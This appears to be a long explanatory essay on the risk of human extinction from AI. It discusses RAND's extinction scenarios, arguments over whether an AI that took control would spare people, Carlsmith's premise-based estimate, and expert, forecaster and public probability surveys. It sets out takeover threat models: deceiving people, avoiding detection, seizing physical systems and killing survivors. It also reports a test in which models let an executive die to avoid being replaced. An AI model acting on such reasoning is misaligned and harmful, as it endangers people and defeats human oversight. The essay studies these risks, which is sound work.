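An AI would have to kill 99.99995 per cent of people to leave only 4,000 survivors. The RAND team thought engineered diseases could probably be almost 100 per cent lethal, but communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion on this scenario: "we cannot rule out the possibility".

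**Climate.** Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic produced in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat that could refute the team's hypothesis. It adds that AI's role is unclear, because an AI would have to run a huge chemical industry in secret.

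In all these scenarios, the team found, an AI would need four things:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The last requirement is hard to meet. If a disease killed most power-station workers, the electricity would fail and the AI's computers would stop, probably before it had killed the survivors. According to Cotra in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a self-sufficient AI would need mines, factories, chip plants and robots that could repair and expand themselves without human labour. Until something like that exists, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. A system that aimed only for its next score might not be deterred by this, but it would also be unlikely to carry out a plan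 lasting many years.

RAND's study usefully corrects the idea that an AI could cause human extinction just by launching some missiles. It considers three methods, mostly separately, but acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine them, for instance by using nuclear weapons on people who had survived a disease. It also says that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, says that past cataclysms might have wiped out humanity if they had happened today, so a few scattered survivors could not count on being safe.

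The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, makes a more basic objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. An AI could take control without killing everyone, then kill the rest later, by any method and over any length of time. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants. Isolated communities are much easier to wipe out after a war than during it, because the winner controls the food supply and can spend centuries searching for survivors.

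One reader replied that this unfairly changes the question, since RAND had asked only about methods of extinction. The reader is right about what RAND asked, but the Observatory is right that RAND's answer doesn't cover an AI that is already in power. RAND found that extinction would not be plausible unless somebody intended it. That is a reasonable conclusion about warheads, diseases and secret chemical plants, but it doesn't cover MIRI's main scenario, in which factories fill the planet and people could die without anyone intending it.

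### Would the winner keep people alive?

Takeover and extinction are separate events, although people often call both "doom". Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the July attack with Cotra, distinguishes them in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He counts a takeover as ending in extinction if it leads to everyone's death within 300 years. He expects that AI systems with complete power would kill people if they had no reason to spare them, probably as a by-product of industrial growth, but he thinks they might well have a reason.

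Some suggest that people would remain useful to the AI. Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can make 100 solar panels or do 100 repairs in an hour, while a person can make one panel or do two repairs. To do one repair, the AI gives up making one panel, while the person gives up only half a panel. If the AI gives the person three quarters of a panel for each repair, both gain.

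But a person needs land to live on. If panels on that land would power another AI that does 100 repairs an hour, the first AI gains much more by taking the land than by trading with the person. MIRI compares this to horses, which people stopped "trading" with after the car arrived. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a person and a chess program playing together now do worse than the program alone. If an AI wanted a variety of opinions, it could build different AIs to provide them. These replies seem to show decisively that people can't rely on being useful for long. They don't show that people would die out, since there are still millions of horses, mostly because people like them.

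So a great deal depends on whether an AI would care about people at all, and Greenblatt's main argument is that it would need to care very little. He estimates that keeping everyone alive would probably delay an AI's expansion into space by less than a month. If the AI could use the resources of the universe for ten billion years, and its total gain were proportional to the time available, a month's delay would cost it

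(1/12) / 10,000,000,000 ≈ 1 part in 120 billion

An AI willing to use even a billionth of its resources on people could easily keep them alive, though perhaps not in conditions they would like. Greenblatt notes that an AI that cared this little about them might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

He lists three circumstances in which slight concern would not be enough. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay mattered, though an impatient AI would have less reason to attempt a long takeover. Several AIs might be competing so fiercely that none could risk the delay. Or the AI might never get round to something so low on its list of priorities, as people and organisations often don't.

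Readers of the LessWrong version, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, disputed the inference that an AI that cared slightly about people would spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than buying apples 1 per cent of the time. Similarly, an AI could prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them and still not give up a galaxy for their sake, and a billionth of everything it could reach might well amount to a galaxy. Greenblatt answered that he meant a willingness to make small sacrifices, however rich one is. Few people would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy, even if they cared a great deal about galaxies.

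That is a fair description of many people, but whether it describes an AI depends on how training shapes it, and nobody knows how to check. The objection is strongest for an AI that cares only about how much of something, such as paperclips, exists in the universe. It is weaker for an AI whose preferences are a jumble of habits and rules learned from human writing, which is closer to what developers have built so far.

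Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI would have to care in just the right way. People who love nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might first edit them to suit its taste. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or hold humanity forever to the values of the 2020s. The supplement's seven such examples make a good case that slight concern would not produce a good future, but a weaker case for extinction, because people survive in some form in most of them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the examples are illustrations rather than predictions and that they don't expect events to get even that far.

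An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive because someone else wanted it to. Greenblatt suggests that it might one day meet aliens who would reward it for having done so. It might also engage in acausal trade, a proposed kind of bargain between parties who can never communicate, in which each does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same. In the discussion, he gave about a 75 per cent chance that some kind of trade would give an AI enough reason to keep people alive, provided that the AI cared about such bargains and nobody offered more for something else. He gave only a 35 per cent chance that it would care enough about people by itself, so much of his optimism depends on beings that nobody has observed. One reader pointed out that whoever offered the most might want people frozen or kept in a zoo.

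The remaining danger is that an AI would kill people to win. In one test by Anthropic, cited in MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, most models were willing to let an executive die when he threatened to replace them and his aims conflicted with theirs. The set-up was highly artificial, but it at least shows that a model can treat a death as a means to an end. Some of Greenblatt's readers thought mass killing would be the obvious strategy, since people left alive might fire missiles or build a rival AI. Leaders of human coups limit bloodshed partly because they need people to rule over, but an AI would not need them.

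Greenblatt replied that an AI could often do better by gaining control slowly, because an early attack would unite people against it. Taking all the causes together, he guessed that a takeover would lead to extinction about 25 per cent of the time and kill about 35 per cent of people on average the rest of the time, so the expected share of people killed is about half:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

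He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and he later became somewhat gloomier about deaths from industrial growth.

An AI's power matters as much as its goals. While it depends on human workers, killing them would destroy it too. Once it is so powerful that people cannot threaten it, it no longer needs to kill them for its own safety. Deliberate mass killing would make most sense for an AI between these stages, which has its own robots and power stations but is still vulnerable to human weapons.

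## How likely is each outcome, and how good are the estimates?

Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 25 per cent is the chance of extinction if AI systems take over, not the chance that they take over. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. People have instead either multiplied the probabilities of the steps in an argument, like the six steps from escape to extinction, or asked many people what they think.

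### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of the first kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

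| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would bring them, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
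| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. He kept the fourth at 65 per cent partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and frighten people into acting. He set the fifth at only 40 per cent because $1 trillion of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is far less severe than humanity losing power. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

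Small disagreements about the premises can move the total that far. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of Carlsmith's first five premises raises the product to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8 per cent, a nearly sevenfold difference. His own low and high inputs gave about 1 per cent and 40 per cent, and he admitted that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood.

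Events can also change the overall estimate. Someone who thinks the agents of 2026 have settled the first two premises would set both to 100 per cent and, leaving the other probabilities unchanged, get about 10 per cent. But the others would probably change too. Carlsmith's 40 per cent for the third premise allowed for decades of research on making such systems safe, and there is less time for that research if the systems arrive early.

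Multiplying also lets an author push the total down just by adding steps, because people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100 per cent. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give 35 per cent, and twenty give 12 per cent, even if the extra ten are nearly certain once the others have happened and so should barely change the total. To guard against this, Carlsmith redid the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, as he more or less concedes, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

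The other mistake is to treat the product as the chance of the disaster, when it is only the chance of reaching the disaster by one route. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive at all. Carlsmith therefore calls his figure a lower bound and would add a point or two for near variants of his story. He leaves out people who use obedient AI to seize power. If there were three independent routes to catastrophe and each had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

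1 − (1 − 0.05)³ ≈ 14%

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy people.
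- People reliably detect and disable any system whose goals do.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail:

risk = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × (1 − *s*₃) × (1 − *s*₄)

Here each *s* is the chance that one way works if the ones before it have failed. The risk is 0.01 per cent if every *s* is 90 per cent, 6.25 per cent if every *s* is 50 per cent, and 66 per cent if every *s* is 10 per cent.

The three philosophers use this to challenge optimists. Suppose you think there is an 80 per cent chance that barriers or a ban will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, you must also be more than 75 per cent sure that good goals or good policing would save people if AI did become that powerful. The philosophers doubt that anyone can justify so much confidence, and conclude that the risk is at least about 5 per cent.

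That happens to match Carlsmith's first figure, but the two estimates cover different periods and outcomes. Carlsmith stopped at 2070, while Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the next few thousand years. For them, "not surviving" includes near-extinction and a world where people can no longer make meaningful choices, but not one where AI systems govern and leave people's private lives alone. The long horizon matters a great deal in their reply to the critic Rory Svarc, who defended the third way of surviving. They answered that AI systems' goals would have to stay safe for thousands of years, and that even ordinary countries might cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction in that time.

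Overlooking a way of surviving makes this method's estimate too high, whereas Carlsmith's total is too low if it leaves out a route to disaster. Adding a fifth way of surviving, with an even chance of working, would cut this method's estimate from 6.25 per cent to about 3 per cent.

### What AI researchers answered

The research group AI Impacts has carried out the largest surveys. In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences answered questions nearly identical to those in its 2016 and 2022 surveys. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent.

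The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. So the 5 per cent often quoted as the view of AI researchers is only the median answer of a very divided group.

AI Impacts also worded the question in other ways. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports a mean estimate of 14.4 per cent when the question covered only the next 100 years. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. All of them answered before AI agents were widely used.

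A newer study's estimates look much more alarming at first sight. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer in several rounds, read one another's reasons and may change their answers. Of 24 kinds of risk, the experts gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities the highest chance of leading to catastrophe within five years, 21.5 per cent, assuming that nobody took extra precautions.

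But a "catastrophe" in this study could be a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or some comparable harm to society. By Carlsmith's figures, Hurricane Katrina cost $160 billion, so a single very expensive computer failure would qualify. The experts also gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with sensible precautions. If the risks were independent, at least one catastrophe within five years would then be about 71 per cent likely:

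1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

The risks overlap, so the experts weren't committed to a combined figure that high, but probably few of them had added up their answers. Saeri and colleagues warn that the estimates summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could shift the estimates.

### What forecasters answered

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records at predicting events in the near future. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the answers from May and June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in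 which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by the end of | Median if progress is slow | Median if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To combine the two columns into one estimate, you would need to know how likely each scenario is. The experts estimated something different, that 23 per cent of the panel would later say the rapid scenario was the closest to what had happened. Someone can be sure that 23 of 100 jurors will vote to convict without thinking there is a 23 per cent chance of a conviction. In 2025 the institute reported the experts' figure as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report after readers complained, as one of them recounts in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

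The panel also considered smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. The experts thought that if such a disaster did happen, there was about a one in four chance it would happen by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 15 per cent by that year. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 21.5 per cent to one kind of risk alone, over a slightly shorter period. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the harms to society that only Saeri and colleagues' definition included. The panel answered a few weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, which may have changed some minds.

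Experts and superforecasters don't always agree so closely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2 per cent, and AI experts put it at 12 per cent. The two groups' accuracy so far doesn't settle the disagreement. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they had done about equally well on the 38 tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025.

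Debate hasn't settled the question either. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who weren't, and had them try to work out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups began roughly 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe and closed the gap by about one point. They were closer when they estimated the chance of a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, with a median of 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent among the worried group. People who seem to disagree about whether AI is dangerous may therefore disagree mostly about how soon it could cause severe harm.

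### How easily the answers change

The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates. When the institute asked people in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked for the odds as "1 in" some number, the median was about 1 in 15 million. Probably few people think of giving a percentage as small as 0.00001. Neither figure can be worth much, because the answer depends so heavily on the format.

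This affects experts too. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated when machines could do most jobs as well as a typical person and when they could fully automate labour. The median dates for these two similar milestones were more than 69 years apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment. Before the event, the median audience answer was 40 to 60 per cent, about ten times the researchers' median. People who go to a talk about AI risk are more likely to be worried about it already, and the organisers had also added a remark about AI development being "unimpeded". Selection affects specialists too. Carlsmith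 noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues, who were "heavily" selected for being concerned. Surveys of AI researchers are biased in another way, because people who expect little of AI are less likely to make a career of it.

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, which is how they get better. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that forecasts of existential risk get such feedback very slowly, and that it is hard to find nearer events that would stand in for the distant ones. Suppose one person gives a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in the next decade and another gives 10 per cent. If the decade passes safely, the evidence favours the first person by a factor of only

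0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

If it doesn't, there may be nobody left to keep score.

Short-term forecasts about AI can be checked, and some have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast of scores on tests related to AI research was mostly accurate. Three quarters of those forecasters also thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their success with test scores is a reason to take seriously their forecasts of when AI will reach new capabilities, but it is little evidence about whether a very capable AI would kill people.

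Agreement among forecasters is no substitute for feedback on whether their forecasts were right. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. But 18 per cent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating their training data. If so, their answers are not independent. More expensive models gave somewhat higher estimates, and Kauk could not determine why.

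### What prominent people think

In September 2026, a public warning by researchers at Anthropic prompted many people to give personal estimates, often labelled p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Axios collected several, and a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives three more.

| Person | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom" |
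| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, with no date |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | 10–20% | "Doom" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction within ten years |

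Averaging the estimates in this table would be a mistake, because hardly any two are for the same event. Some people use "doom" for extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess", and he evidently included himself.

Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and one of the best-known sceptics, also calls any figure a wild guess. He would say only that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at below 0.01 per cent. His comparison is consistent with a much higher figure, since the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4 per cent.

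Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human feedback, said in November 2026 that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He was speaking at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require it.

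Christiano was more specific in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), where he says that the risk of takeover over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. By the next day, this rough comparison had become a headline figure in Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the risk over the next three years near 50 per cent if AI companies take no proactive steps.

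The two numbers look inconsistent, because a steady 10 per cent a year adds up to only 27 per cent over three years:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

To reach 50 per cent over three years, the risk would have to be about 21 per cent every year. But the one-year figure allows for some caution by the companies and the three-year figure doesn't, and Christiano may expect the risk to grow as AI improves. His estimate depends heavily on how soon he expects superintelligence. He thinks there is about a one in three chance it will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Someone who thought this impossible could accept nearly everything else he says and still put the one-year risk close to zero.

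Some people report only which way their opinion has moved. After reading about the July attack, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 471* that his worry about people losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot". He gave no number, which seems sensible, since someone can learn from one incident that they were too relaxed without learning the right probability.

### Outcomes that almost nobody has estimated

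Most of these questions combine very different futures in one answer. The researchers' 5 per cent covers both human extinction and a future where people live comfortably but have permanently lost all power to machines. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* is a rare attempt to separate the possibilities, though even its definition of catastrophe includes a future in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls far short of its potential.

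For failures that people manage to contain, the nearest thing to an estimate is the forecasting panel's 62 per cent chance of a disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The forecasters mostly had in mind errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, so the figure doesn't measure how often an AI would escape and then be caught. For people using AI to seize power, the panel's estimate is a slightly closer match. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040. But that could also happen without AI, through human soldiers and officials.

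There are hardly any estimates of how likely people are to lose influence slowly without any AI escaping, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. There are also hardly any for AI systems sharing the world with people or ignoring them, for an AI stopping of its own accord, or for an emergency shutdown working. This is partly because these outcomes are hard to define. It is much harder to say when a country's citizens stopped mattering to its government than whether humanity has died out.

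A 5 per cent estimate for extinction or disempowerment does not imply a 95 per cent chance of a good future, because the remaining 95 per cent also includes futures in which a human dictator commands an army of obedient machines.
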